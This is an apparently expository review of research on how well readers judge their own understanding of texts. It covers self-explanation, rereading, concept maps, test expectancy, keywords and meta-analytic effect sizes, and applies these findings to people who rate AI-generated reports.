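Thomas Griffin, Jennifer Wiley and Keith Thiede introduced self-explanation to this field in 2008, with instructions adapted from the psychologist Michelene Chi's research on learning. They told students to explain to themselves "the meaning and relevance of each sentence or paragraph" to the text as a whole. They also suggested that students ask themselves what each paragraph adds, how it relates to earlier ones, and whether it says something important about the main theme or raises new questions. Students then saw a 50-word example text with sample comments on each sentence, and received no further training.

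One of the texts was about ice ages. Its first paragraph says that glaciers locked up so much water that the sea level fell, and its second says that carbon dioxide traps heat that would otherwise escape into space. A student explaining the second paragraph might think, "So more carbon dioxide makes the Earth warmer. Then the glaciers would melt and the water would run back into the sea, so the sea should rise." This conclusion isn't in the excerpt, but students had to answer a test question about whether higher levels of carbon dioxide lead to higher sea levels. Another student might try to connect the paragraphs and find that they can't say what carbon dioxide has to do with the sea, which gives them a good reason to give the text a low rating.

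Trying to explain a text therefore both builds the situation model and exposes gaps in it. This is why self-explanation should work without a delay. Readers can write an immediate summary from remembered sentences, but they can't use those sentences to explain a connection that the text leaves out. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede argue that the attempt is enough, even if the explanation is poor, because a failed attempt is also informative.

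Readers can explain a text to themselves without instructions, but research cited in *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) shows that many learners do so only when prompted.

### Rereading and self-explanation

The 2008 experiments also tested a simpler remedy, reading the text twice. Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede (2000), in *The rereading effect*, had already found that students judged their comprehension more accurately after two readings (average gammas of .57 in their first experiment and .55 in their second) than after one (.24 and .19).

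Griffin, Wiley and Thiede thought that rereading helped by freeing attention. A reader has to do two separate tasks at once, understanding the text and monitoring that understanding. Someone struggling to follow the sentences has little attention left to notice how well they understand the text. The second reading is easier, which leaves more attention for monitoring. If they are right, rereading should mainly help people who find the first reading hard.

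In their first experiment, 72 psychology students read four texts of 650 to 900 words, on volcanoes, evolution, ice ages, and race and IQ. After each text, they rated their understanding, then judged 16 to 20 statements as true or false. The statements tested inferences, not memory for details. Half of the students read each text once, while the others read it quickly for the gist and then again more carefully. The average correlation between ratings and scores was .22 after one reading and .46 after two.

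As predicted, the weaker readers gained most from rereading. Reading skill accounted for 25 percent of the differences in accuracy among students who read once, but none among those who read twice. The researchers could estimate skill from students' average scores on the same tests without circularity, because a student's average score does not determine whether they ranked the texts correctly.

The second experiment, with 92 students, added a group who explained the text to themselves during the second reading. It also measured working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something else. Students had to check sentences or sums while remembering letters or words. These were the results:

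| Condition | Average correlation | Differences in accuracy explained by reading skill | Differences in accuracy explained by working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read once | .21 | 16% | 21% |
| Read twice | .39 | 1% | 1% |
| Read twice, explaining the second time | .63 | 1% | 0% |

As before, rereading helped students with weak reading skills or low working memory, but its average gain over a single reading was not statistically reliable this time. Self-explanation produced a reliable further gain over rereading, and the size of that gain did not depend on reading skill or working memory.

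The researchers concluded that rereading and self-explanation solve different problems. Skilled readers already had enough attention for monitoring, so a second reading helped them little. They were probably still judging by poor cues, such as how much they remembered. Explaining the text gave all readers a better cue. However, with about 30 students per group and only four texts behind each student's correlation, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between stronger and weaker readers.

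Students who explained spent longer on each text, about 366 seconds compared with 320 for those who only reread, so they might simply have monitored more, using the same cues as everyone else. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede reasonably reply that skilled readers should then have benefited from rereading too, since it gave them more opportunity to monitor. But the researchers did not ask students what cues they used.

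For a rater, 46 seconds would not be much extra time on a text of this length. But that is the extra time compared with a second reading, so a rater who would otherwise read a report only once would also have to add the time it takes to reread it.

Explaining the texts to themselves did not reliably raise the students' test scores or change their average rating. It mainly changed which texts they rated highly. If raters responded in the same way, they would send back about as many reports as before, but more of those would be reports they hadn't understood.

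Self-explanation is best known as a way to learn. Bisra pooled 69 comparisons and found that prompting people to explain improved their learning by about half a standard deviation. Test scores may not have improved here because the students got no practice or feedback on their explanations, which studies that aim to improve comprehension often provide.

Studies of rereading alone have had mixed results. Chiang, Therriault and Franks found no benefit in 2010, with average gammas of .18 after two readings and .19 after one. Margolin and Snyder found none in 2018 with texts containing negated statements, where the averages were .29 and .37. Rereading may help only people who struggle the first time, which could explain the mixed results because samples differ in how many such readers they include. But the texts and tests also differed, so other explanations are possible.

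### A success and a failure

Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, tested self-explanation again in the last of four experiments. They assigned 160 undergraduates to four groups of 40. One group explained the texts while reading and another read them without special instructions. The other two groups also learned what kind of test to expect, which improved accuracy further. The instructions for explaining were much the same as in 2008, but students were also asked to explain to themselves what the previous paragraph had meant before they moved on.

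The average gamma was .46 for students who explained and .08 for those who only read. This means the first group ordered about 73 percent of untied pairs of texts correctly, and the second about 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Explaining helped students predict their scores on comprehension questions but not on questions about details, and as in 2008 it did not reliably improve the scores themselves.

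Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley had obtained a very different result in 2014, in the second experiment of a study on illustrations. The average gamma was −.05 for 23 students who explained the texts and .18 for 24 who did not. Although these groups were small, chance is unlikely to account for the whole difference between the two experiments. In their meta-analysis, Prinz and colleagues put the effect at 0.89 standard deviations in the 2019 experiment (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.35) and −0.32 in the 2014 experiment (−0.89 to 0.25), and the intervals don't overlap. Differences between laboratories are not an obvious explanation either, since Wiley worked on both experiments, and Prinz and colleagues found the students, texts and procedures very similar.

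The best clue to why explaining didn't help is what students said they had based their judgments on. *A Metacomprehension Study* (Brasfield, 2024) describes how Jaeger and Wiley separated cues that reflect comprehension, such as making connections while reading, from other cues, such as familiarity with the topic. Students who reported comprehension cues judged their understanding more accurately. But students who explained the texts did not report these cues more often than the others, and if anything reported them less often. The result doesn't contradict the idea that situation-model cues improve judgments, because explaining didn't get students to use those cues in this experiment.

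Prinz and colleagues suggest that explaining while reading may have overloaded the students, leaving too little attention to notice how their explanations were going. They cite a similar finding by Martine Baars and her co-authors that secondary school students who explained the steps of a problem's solution to themselves did not become better at judging their own performance, although producing all or part of a solution does improve such judgments. Prinz and colleagues also note that self-explanation has consistently worked when students did it during a second reading.

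This last argument is weaker than it looks. Prinz and colleagues cite two experiments for it, one from 2008 and one whose data later went into the 2019 paper. But students in the 2019 experiment were instructed to explain each text as they read it, with no mention of a second reading, and accuracy still rose. If overload was the problem in 2014, it is unclear why such similar students coped in the 2019 experiment.

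Overload should also affect people with low working memory most. *The Impact of Strategy Instruction and Timing of Estimates* (Linderholm and Zhao, 2008) offers some support for this. Readers with high working memory were most accurate when they used an explanation strategy and estimated their performance immediately, while the strategy made no difference to readers with low working memory. However, Linderholm and Zhao measured how far estimates were from actual scores, not whether readers ranked texts correctly. Readers with low working memory were also generally more accurate, so they may have had less room to improve. In the 2008 experiment by Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, working memory did not affect the benefit of explaining, but those students had already read the text once.

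Effort might also have misled the students without overloading them, because people tend to take hard mental work as a sign that they are learning poorly. A student who struggled to explain a paragraph about volcanoes but succeeded may have given that text a low rating because of the struggle. An experiment could test both ideas by measuring working memory and assigning students to explain during either the first or the second reading. Until this is settled, it would be sensible to let raters read a long report once before they start explaining it.

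### Explaining in real courses

*Improving Metacomprehension Accuracy in an Undergraduate Course Context* (Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) tested self-explanation in a research methods course, where the readings overlap more than most laboratory texts do. Students who explained their readings and were told to expect comprehension questions judged their understanding more accurately than a comparison group. They also studied more strategically and learned more. Because the students received both instructions together, the study can't show how much explaining contributed.

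A later project led by Wiley did test explaining separately, with about 1,000 first-year students in introductory psychology at a university where many students arrive underprepared. According to the funder's summary, the Institute of Education Sciences' *Exploring the Mediators and Moderators of Metacomprehension Accuracy* (2016), most students were poor at judging their understanding when the course began. They were worse than is typical in laboratory experiments, probably because the readings were so similar. Judgments improved more among students who explained their readings than among those who made up examples or took practice tests, and less-prepared students benefited too.

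The project also found that explaining helped students learn from restudying material later in the course, but only when they explained immediately before restudying. This fits an argument by Griffin and colleagues that activities such as self-explanation improve judgments as a by-product, by producing useful cues about the text being read, and that there is no reason to think they teach a skill people will apply to the next text. An employer should therefore not expect much from a one-day course on self-explanation, because raters would have to explain each report they judged.

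It is less clear whether readers should also explain to themselves the texts they choose to restudy. In Brasfield's second experiment, students chose texts to restudy, and then 39 of them restudied by explaining and 40 by rereading. The results did not support Brasfield's prediction that the method of restudy would affect how much students gained from their choice of texts.

### Concept maps

A concept map shows the ideas in a text as labels joined by lines. For the ice age text, a student might connect "carbon dioxide" to "temperature," "temperature" to "glaciers" and "glaciers" to "sea level." If a label has no lines attached, the student can see that a connection is missing. The map also stays on the page, so the student doesn't have to remember earlier connections while reading on, which should reduce the risk of overload.

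Thiede and colleagues tried concept maps in 2010 with students from a remedial reading course. Prinz and colleagues list 19 students, whose average gamma was .66 with maps and .30 without. That gain of .36 is close to the .40 that remedial students gained with delayed summaries in the first experiment of the 2010 paper. The maps also improved the students' comprehension, which the summaries had not done. Students reported judging their understanding by how many suitable connections they could make. With so few students, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.97 standard deviations.

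In 2012, Redford, Thiede, Wiley and Griffin compared seventh graders who built their own concept maps, received finished ones or had none. As with keywords, only the students who produced the maps themselves judged their comprehension more accurately than those without maps. Prinz and colleagues give average gammas of .41 for 16 students who built maps and .04 for 24 who had none. A diagram that an AI system supplies with its report may therefore help a rater follow the argument, but it is unlikely to help them judge whether they have understood it.

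Maps take more preparation than self-explanation. The students in both experiments received extensive training, whereas the instructions for self-explanation fit on a page.

### Explaining to others, aloud or in writing

People often discover that they don't understand something when they try to explain it to someone else. Fukaya (2013) tested whether expecting to explain a text is enough to improve readers' judgments of their comprehension, and found that only producing an explanation made those judgments more accurate. Expecting to teach can still affect how much people learn from a text (Guerrero and Wiley, 2021). So if an employer warned raters that they might have to defend a decision to a manager, the raters might read more carefully, but Fukaya's result suggests that they would have to give the explanation to become better at judging what they had understood.

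In the successful experiments by Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, students explained the texts to themselves silently, and their judgments were among the most accurate in this field. Writing is therefore not essential, but the experiments did not compare silent explanations with written or spoken ones. Writing might help by making students turn vague thoughts into complete sentences, or it might add to the load on those who are already struggling.

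It is also unclear whether raters would explain reports to themselves. The 2008 researchers checked that students were following the instructions by comparing reading times, which is weak evidence about what any one student was thinking. A rater with forty reports to approve could easily skip a silent explanation. A written one takes longer, but a supervisor could read it and notice if it merely repeats the report's conclusion. Neither kind of explanation would make the report's claims any truer, and explaining a false claim can make it more believable.

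Employers would not need to write new prompts for each report. In an online experiment with 126 people, Bisra compared general prompts that suit any text with prompts about a particular passage. Readers who received general prompts did better on short-answer questions than readers who received specific prompts or none. Bisra measured learning rather than the accuracy of judgments, but Griffin, Wiley and Thiede also used general prompts.

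## Do practice tests improve judgments?

Practice tests could improve students' judgments, since students often discover what they haven't understood by failing one. Researchers use "practice test" to mean either a quiz on the text that readers are about to judge or a set of sample questions about other texts, which shows readers what kind of test to expect. Quizzes on the same text have produced modest and inconsistent gains in accuracy. In one experiment, students who expected inference questions and had seen sample questions had an average gamma of .53, compared with .16 for students who didn't know what to expect, but a recent attempt to reproduce this effect failed.

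### Quizzes on the same text

A reader who has already taken a quiz on a text can remember how it went and expect a similar result next time. Griffin and colleagues point out that this turns a prediction into a "postdiction," a judgment based on a test already taken. Postdictions are generally more accurate than predictions, but readers can make them without considering how well they understood the text.

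Maki and Serra tested practice quizzes in *Role of practice tests in the accuracy of test predictions on text material* (1992). The quizzes made students' predictions only modestly more accurate, and only when the final test repeated the same questions. This makes sense if students were remembering how they had done on particular questions. A student who answered a practice question correctly can expect to get it right again, but has learned little about how they would do on a different one.

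A quiz would be of limited use for improving a rater's judgment of their own understanding. If an employer had good questions about a report, the rater's score on them would be better evidence of understanding than the rater's prediction of that score. Someone would also have to write new questions for every report.

Quizzes may be more useful against overconfidence. *Enhanced monitoring accuracy and test performance* (Händel, Harder and Dresel, 2020) reviews several studies in which students who took repeated tests became less overconfident. Practice at making predictions seems to help less. In one of these studies, vocabulary practice reduced students' overestimation, but practice at judging their own learning did not reduce it further. In another, students predicted their scores on 13 exams and were still overconfident at the end.

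Practice tests can also be followed by less accurate judgments. Bol and Hacker (2001), in *A comparison of the effects of practice tests and traditional review*, studied 59 graduate students in two sections of a research methods course. The section that took practice tests scored lower on the multiple-choice part of the midterm and predicted those scores less accurately. The two sections may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that every quiz will help.

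Little and McDaniel suggest in *Metamemory monitoring and control following retrieval practice for text* that one reason quizzes might mislead readers is that recall of a text, unlike recall of a word pair, may be hard to judge. Someone who recalls half of an argument may think they have recalled all of it.

### Writing one's own questions

Readers can also write their own quiz. In *Selective Benefits of Question Self-Generation and Answering for Remembering Expository Text*, Bugg and McDaniel (2012) randomly assigned 48 students to three groups of 16. All of them read four passages of about 300 words. One group then reread each passage. The other two imagined they were teachers preparing a test and wrote three questions and answers for each passage while they could still see it. One of these groups wrote detail questions, which could be answered from a single sentence. The other wrote conceptual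 questions, which required combining information from several sentences. One such question was why crevasses are dangerous for travelers in Antarctica.

After finishing all four passages, students predicted how well they would remember the details and the concepts in each one. They then took a test with both kinds of questions. These are the results for the conceptual questions:

| Group | Average prediction (%) | Average score (%) | Bias (points) | Average correlation between prediction and score |
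|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread | 75 | 50 | +25 | .04 |
| Wrote detail questions | 70 | 47 | +23 | .10 |
| Wrote conceptual questions | 69 | 66 | +3 | −.16 |

Writing conceptual questions almost eliminated overconfidence because students who wrote them scored much higher than the other groups while making similar predictions. Bugg and McDaniel warn against reading the lower bias as better monitoring, and relative accuracy was close to zero in all three groups. An employer who measured only the average gap between raters' confidence and their scores could mistake a study method that improved comprehension for one that improved judgment.

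Timing may explain the poor relative accuracy. Students wrote their questions right after reading, with the passage open, but made their predictions only after the last passage. Like writing keywords immediately after reading, the task gave them little evidence of what they would understand later. Writing questions from memory after a delay might work better. The experiment could also have been too small to detect a real benefit, with 16 students per group and four passages per student.

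### Telling readers what the test will ask

Sample questions about other texts may change what readers look for when they judge how well they understood a text, even though the questions give them no information about how well they understood that text. In 2011, Thiede, Wiley and Griffin found signs of this among graduate students in education, whose predictions depended on the kind of test they expected. But those students already knew about different kinds of reading questions, and the study had no group without a test expectation. In 2019, Griffin and colleagues published four experiments with undergraduates, the first of which included such a group.

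In that experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 120 students to three groups. All the students read three practice texts and then six others, on subjects such as volcanoes and monetary policy. The researchers told one group to expect a test of their memory for specific details, and gave them detail questions on the practice texts. They told another group to expect a test of their ability to make connections across a text, and gave them inference questions. The third group knew only that there would be a test.

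After each of the six main texts, students predicted how many of five questions they would answer correctly. They all then took a detail test and an inference test on every text, so the researchers could compare the same predictions with both sets of scores.

For inference questions, the average gamma was .53 among students who expected them and .16 among students with no particular expectation. The first group correctly ordered more than three-quarters of untied pairs of texts, compared with 58 percent for the second.

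Students who were not told what type of question to expect predicted their scores on detail questions better than their scores on inference questions. Expecting detail questions widened this gap. Expecting inference questions reversed it, but also made students worse at predicting their scores on detail questions. The instruction seems to have shifted their judgments from memory to comprehension rather than made them better at judging both.

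That is probably a good trade for a rater, who can look up a figure in a report but not a connection the report doesn't state. Guerrero and Wiley (2018) gave 96 undergraduates texts and questions much like these in *Effects of text availability and reasoning processes on test performance*. Students who could consult the texts during the test did much better on detail questions than students who couldn't, but no better on inference questions.

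### Why the expectation helps

The students in the first experiment received both a description of the test and sample questions. In the second, Griffin and colleagues gave each of 80 students only one of the two. Sample questions alone had no effect. Students who had just answered 15 inference questions on the practice texts still predicted their scores on detail questions better than their scores on inference questions. A short description of the test alone reversed this pattern.

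Griffin and colleagues suggest that students mistook the sample inference questions for difficult memory questions. Both kinds are multiple-choice, so they look alike, and students may be used to school tests that mainly cover details. In a separate check, people who had definitions of both kinds sorted the questions correctly more than 80 percent of the time, so the difference is fairly easy to see for someone who knows to look for it.

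This suggests that unaided judgments are so poor because many readers take understanding a text to mean remembering what it said, so they rely on a cue that suits detail questions. A description of the test specifies which ability they should judge, whereas the question "How well did you understand this?" leaves that open. Griffin and colleagues inferred this explanation from the pattern of correlations and did not ask students what they expected or which cues they used.

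The expectation could instead have changed how students read. Students who expect test questions about connections may look for them, and so build a better situation model that gives them better cues. What readers do with a text can affect their judgments. Bugg and McDaniel describe an earlier experiment in which some students sorted scrambled sentences into a coherent paragraph, while others filled in missing letters. Those who sorted sentences were better at predicting their scores on conceptual questions, and those who filled in letters were better at predicting their scores on detail questions.

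In their third experiment, Griffin and colleagues ruled out changes in reading as the whole explanation. Their 72 students read all six texts before learning what kind of test to expect, and then made their predictions. Students told to expect inference questions still predicted their inference scores more accurately than their detail scores, although they could no longer change how they read. The other two groups showed the opposite tendency, but not reliably. Students must therefore have been choosing different cues when judging their understanding. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, so an expectation may help more if readers have it from the start, perhaps because they then notice more signs of understanding or confusion as they read. An employer could remind raters what counts as understanding just before they score a report, but it would be better to tell them before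 they read it.

### Combining expectation and self-explanation

In the fourth experiment, self-explanation raised the average gamma for inference questions from .08 to .46, and the expectation alone raised it to .51. The students who had only the expectation did no extra work on the six main texts, yet they judged their understanding about as accurately as those who explained every paragraph to themselves.

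Students who had the expectation and also explained the texts made more accurate judgments than students who had only the expectation or only explained the texts, by about half a standard deviation in each comparison. It seems more plausible that explaining a text produces good cues and the expectation leads readers to rely on them than that the expectation mainly prompts students to explain texts to themselves. In the second case, it should have added little for students who were already explaining. Neither the expectation nor self-explanation reliably raised test scores.

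Griffin and colleagues argue that an expectation about the test is better than self-explanation in one respect: readers can apply it to new texts without further help. Raters might need to hear only once what counts as understanding. The experiments support this over a short period, since students formed the expectation from practice texts and applied it to different ones. They don't show whether raters would still apply it a month later, especially if no test ever came.

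### A failed replication

Brasfield tested the method again in the first experiment of the 2024 dissertation, with 131 undergraduates at the University of Alabama. Brasfield took the texts and inference questions from Griffin and colleagues, adapting the texts somewhat. Brasfield told 66 students to expect a memory test and 65 to expect a comprehension test, and explained to each group what that meant. All then took inference tests. The expectation had no reliable effect on relative accuracy (p = .199), which stayed close to the usual level for unaided readers.

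The sample was large enough that it should almost certainly have revealed an effect as large as the one in the fourth experiment of 2019. Brasfield considers two possible reasons for the failure, students' motivation and the use of five texts instead of six, but has no good evidence for either. Many students also reported summarizing the texts or explaining them to themselves, although the instructions were only to read them. This could have reduced the difference between the groups.

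Another possible reason is that Brasfield described the test but gave students no sample questions. In three of the four experiments by Griffin and colleagues, students who expected inference questions received both a description and samples. The evidence that a description is enough comes from the second experiment, in which only 20 students received a description of the inference test without samples. Students given only a description may know to look for connections but not have a clear idea of which kind count. An experiment with larger groups could settle this by comparing a description alone with a description plus samples.

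Evidence from real courses doesn't resolve the disagreement. According to Brasfield, the comparison group in the 2016 research methods course also expected a comprehension test, but received no description of what comprehension involves. Their judgments were less accurate, which suggests that telling students to expect a comprehension test isn't enough by itself. But the other group received the description together with self-explanation, so the description may not be the reason for the difference.

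The method remains promising. It tended to do particularly well in the meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues, which predates Brasfield's experiment. An employer who wants to try it should probably use both parts. Raters could learn that understanding a report means being able to work out things it doesn't state, and then practice on an earlier report with questions such as what would happen to a town's wells in a dry year.

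## How large and how dependable are the gains?

The remedies improve readers' judgments on average, but the size of the improvement varies widely between experiments. The best overall estimate comes from the 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues, which combines 28 comparisons from 17 papers, with 2,236 participants. Adults who wrote summaries or keywords after a delay benefited fairly consistently. Results for children are mixed, and there is little sign that the remedies cure overconfidence.

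### The average gain

Relative accuracy averaged .14 without a remedy and .41 with one. Treated as gammas, these averages mean that readers ordered about 57 percent of untied pairs of texts correctly without a remedy and about 70 percent with one. Six texts make 15 pairs, so readers using a remedy would typically order two more pairs correctly and still get four or five wrong.

Prinz and colleagues estimated the gain at 0.46 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.60). With a gain of that size, readers with and without a remedy still overlap a lot. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one with the remedy would judge their own comprehension more accurately about 63 percent of the time.

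The comparison groups may make the remedies look a little more effective than they are. Their average correlation of .14 is well below the .24 that the same researchers found for unaided readers in general. The tests probably explain part of this difference, because the meta-analysis of remedies included only questions that required inference or application. But a remedy also looks more effective when the control group happens to do badly, and journals are more likely to publish experiments that succeed. Measured against .24, the average correlation would rise by .17 instead of .27.

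Prinz and colleagues looked for signs of unpublished failures and found that small experiments with weak results seemed to be missing. When they added four hypothetical experiments to fill the gap, the estimated gain fell only slightly, to 0.41 (0.28 to 0.54).

Variation between experiments is a bigger problem. The researchers estimated that 65 percent of it reflected real differences in how well the remedies worked and that the rest was chance. Their figures imply that the true gain in a new experiment of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations. An employer introducing one of these remedies could reasonably expect some benefit, but might get none.

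The average may not apply to raters. Prinz and colleagues excluded experiments that used illustrated texts or let readers consult the texts during the test, but raters can usually look back at an output while they score it, and many outputs contain charts.

### Comparing the methods

These are the results for each method. Gains and effects are in standard deviations, and the fourth column gives the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain:

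| Method | Comparisons | Gain in relative accuracy (95% interval) | Variation beyond chance | Effect on comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test expectancy | 3 | 0.84 (0.40 to 1.27) | under 1% | 0.36 |
| Delayed diagrams | 2 | 0.72 (0.22 to 1.21) | under 1% | 0.11 |
| Delayed summaries | 6 | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.77) | 77% | −0.17 |
| Concept maps | 2 | 0.47 (−0.08 to 1.03) | under 1% | 0.67 |
| Delayed keywords | 7 | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.61) | 67% | 0.06 |
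| Self-explanation | 2 | 0.34 (−0.20 to 0.89) | 91% | 0.37 |
| Rereading | 6 | 0.32 (0.02 to 0.61) | 68% | 0.18 |

This table's ranking is a poor basis for choosing a method, because the overall differences among the seven methods were no larger than chance could produce. Test expectancy ranks first based on three experiments from a single paper, and Brasfield's later replication failed.

The average for self-explanation combines two experiments, one that found a large gain and one that found a small loss, so it doesn't represent either result. It also leaves out the successful 2008 experiment.

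Almost all of the variation in the table's delayed-summary results comes from one experiment. The five comparisons with college students produced gains between 0.57 and 0.72, a narrow range for such small groups. The sixth, with primary school children, produced a small loss of 0.18. The average of 0.49 across all six therefore probably underestimates the gain for adults.

Delayed diagrams improved comprehension monitoring in both experiments that tested them. School students read all the texts, then completed a diagram of each one after brief training in diagramming. The control group spent that time looking for differences between two pictures, so both groups waited before judging their comprehension.

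Only concept maps reliably improved comprehension itself. Across delayed summaries, keywords and diagrams, the average effect on comprehension was −0.03 (interval −0.17 to 0.11). Writing a summary may show a rater that they haven't understood a report, but they will still have to reread it.

### Few research groups

Thiede, Wiley or Griffin co-wrote the papers behind 21 of the 28 comparisons. The unweighted average gain is 0.56 for those 21 and 0.21 for the seven by other researchers.

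The other teams mostly tested different methods and readers, so this gap doesn't show that the original researchers exaggerated their results. Four of the other teams' seven comparisons found no benefit. Two of these tested rereading, which seems to help only some people, and two came from the experiment with primary school children. The remaining three, two with diagrams and one with keywords, found gains between 0.47 and 0.75. Still, all the evidence that summaries help adults comes from the people who proposed the method, and they may choose texts, write questions or give instructions differently from other teams.

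### An independent replication

In 2020, Waldeyer and Roelle repeated the keyword experiment at a German university with 109 students, one of whom they later excluded. An online atlas of replications lists their study as a successful replication of the 2005 keyword experiments by Thiede and colleagues. Waldeyer and Roelle knew of only one earlier replication that did not involve Thiede.

The students read four new texts, on thunderstorms, the Crusades, academic self-concept and the brain's response to stress. Two groups then wrote five keywords for each text, while a control group had a six-minute break. Everyone rated their comprehension and later answered five inference questions per text. Because of the break, the control group waited as long as the keyword groups before rating the texts, so the wait alone cannot explain a difference between them. This was an improvement on earlier experiments,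 in which students who wrote no keywords had usually rated the texts sooner after reading them.

Students who wrote keywords ranked the texts more accurately. Prinz and colleagues list an average gamma of .43 for one of the keyword groups and .11 for the control group. They estimate the gain at 0.47 standard deviations, but the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.90. Waldeyer and Roelle's own one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, gave p = .021. A two-tailed test would give about .04. The replication supports the keyword method but would not be strong evidence on its own.

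In the same experiment, one of the keyword groups rated the texts, compared their keywords with five that experts had chosen, and then rated the texts again. Their accuracy rose further, while that of the other keyword group did not change. Students apparently find it hard to judge the quality of their own keywords, and the experts' list helped them do so. But this result was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = .047). The researchers had also written each test question to match one of the experts' keywords, so students may have learned from the list what the test would cover. A rater would seldom have such a list, since someone who already understood the output would have to write it.

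### Failures with children

Anique de Bruin, a psychologist at Maastricht University, led the first study of whether children benefit from delayed keywords. De Bruin, Thiede and colleagues (2011), in *Generating Keywords Improves Metacomprehension and Self-Regulation in Elementary and Middle School Children*, tested 94 seventh graders in the United States and 151 fourth and sixth graders in the Netherlands. The children read five or six texts of about 300 to 350 words, and half of them wrote keywords before predicting their scores on inference questions. These were the average gammas:

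| Grade | No keywords | Delayed keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (ages 9–10) | .18 | .11 |
| Sixth (ages 11–12) | .00 | .42 |
| Seventh (ages 12–13) | −.01 | .27 |

The sixth and seventh graders' judgments of their own comprehension improved from chance level to modest accuracy. The fourth graders' judgments did not improve, perhaps because these students could not yet pick out a text's main ideas. Someone who writes down five minor facts about elephants may feel that the task went well but has learned little about whether they understood the text.

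The children also chose which texts they would like to restudy, but did not restudy them. In the Dutch experiment, keywords made both age groups follow their predictions more closely when choosing. Among fourth graders, the average gamma between predictions and choices went from −.10 without keywords to −.40 with them. Keywords did not make their predictions more accurate, so these children were acting more consistently on poor predictions. A summary step could likewise make a rater who writes poor summaries more decisive but no more accurate.

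Engelen and colleagues (2018) found no benefit for primary school children. Prinz and colleagues list average gammas of .05 after delayed summaries, .09 after delayed keywords and .17 with neither. Unlike most participants in other experiments, the children had briefly practiced both tasks beforehand, so a little practice was evidently not enough to produce a benefit.

Age does not explain every failure. Pao (2014), in *Effects of Keyword Generation and Peer Collaboration on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, tested 109 seventh graders in New York City with texts that de Bruin and her co-authors had used with the same grade. One group wrote keywords after reading all five texts, and the other reread them. The average gamma was .06 with keywords and .02 with rereading. Rereading is a demanding comparison because it can itself improve judgments, but both groups were close to guessing, so the keywords'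 failure was not merely a result of rereading working just as well.

Three years later, a much larger experiment by Thiede and others found the opposite in the same grade. Average gammas were .41 for 175 seventh graders with delayed keywords and .04 for 174 without them. The effect at this age is therefore probably positive, but the same exercise can produce very different results in ordinary classrooms.

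Adults in a remedial reading course improved about as much as other students when they wrote delayed summaries, which suggests that raters don't need to be strong readers to benefit. But the texts in that experiment were written for a general audience. A rater checking an AI system's report on an unfamiliar branch of chemistry might, like the fourth graders, be unable to tell whether the points they remember are the important ones.

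### Overconfidence

Most of these experiments tested whether readers could rank texts by how well they had understood them, and few tested whether a remedy brought readers' judgments closer to their actual scores. Waldeyer and Roelle tested both. As they expected, keywords improved students' ranking of the texts (relative accuracy) but did not change how far their judgments were above or below their scores (bias). Across the whole sample, the two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations between .03 and .11.

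Their measure of bias has a weakness, which they acknowledge. Students rated their comprehension from 1 to 5 instead of predicting a score, so the researchers had to convert ratings and scores to a common scale based on each student's distance from the average. If they used the whole sample's average, as seems likely, overall bias had to be zero. The experiment could then show whether keywords changed bias compared with a break, but not whether students were overconfident. In a follow-up with 92 students, comprehension ratings correlated at .75 with predicted test scores, so the ratings were at least a reasonable substitute.

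The experiment with 213 undergraduates in *Effects of keyword tasks and biasing titles on metacognitive monitoring and recall* seems to contradict this result. On a six-point scale, students who wrote keywords after a delay overestimated their learning by 1.79 points on average, compared with 2.08 for those who wrote them immediately. But every group wrote keywords, so the experiment can't show whether delayed keywords reduced overconfidence or immediate keywords increased it. The second explanation would be compatible with Waldeyer and Roelle's finding.

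It is also unclear how much the difference reflected actual learning. The researchers divided each text into 60 ideas, counted how many a student could recall, and sorted the totals into six levels to match the rating scale. On the first test, students recalled fewer than five ideas per text on average, which put most of them at the lowest level. Their overestimation therefore depended almost entirely on how highly they rated themselves. Students in the delayed group wrote fewer keywords (2.5 per text, compared with 4.0), and those who wrote fewer tended to overestimate less. The delayed group may have given lower ratings only because less came to mind.

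The lower ratings did not lead to more learning. Both groups improved by about the same amount after a chance to reread, recalling about seven ideas per text instead of five. The researchers suggest that the laboratory setting encouraged everyone to reread, so overconfident students had little opportunity to stop too early. A rater with a quota to meet has more reason to stop, so lower confidence might make more difference there.

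Titles affected overconfidence twice as much as the timing of the keywords (delayed or immediate) did. Students overestimated their learning by about 2.1 points when a text's title fitted part of its content, and by about 1.5 when the title was irrelevant, such as "Lunar Tides" for a text about navigation. AI systems generally give their reports apt titles and headings, which could lead raters to overestimate how much they have understood.

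In Pao's experiment, writing keywords did not reduce students' overconfidence before the test. Students who wrote keywords expected to answer 77 percent of the questions correctly and got 58 percent. Students who reread the texts expected 72 percent and got 56 percent. After the test, those who had written keywords lowered their estimates to 68 percent, while those who had reread lowered theirs only to 71 percent. Writing keywords may have prepared students to learn from the test, but a rater normally gives approval without taking a test.

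A second experiment by Pao added practice questions, which some students answered alone and others discussed with a classmate. Discussion made students more overconfident overall, but the increase appeared among those who reread the texts and not among those who wrote keywords. Writing keywords may have made students less likely to be swayed by a classmate's confidence. If raters discuss outputs before scoring them, writing keywords before the discussion might help.

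### How much of gamma is noise?

Most experiments gave each reader only four to six texts, so luck strongly affects gamma. A reader who ranks five texts at random, without ties, has about a one in four chance of a gamma of .4 or more, and .4 is roughly the average for readers who used a remedy. Pao's published standard errors imply that gammas within each group had a standard deviation of nearly .7, on a scale from −1 to 1.

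Averaging over many readers removes much of this noise, but most experiments had too few readers. A researcher needs about 75 readers in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.46 standard deviations. Of the 23 comparisons between separate groups in the meta-analysis, 18 had fewer than 50 readers in each group. A remedy may still work even if an experiment of that size finds no benefit. Any statistically significant benefit it does find is likely to be an overestimate, because a smaller gain would not have reached significance.

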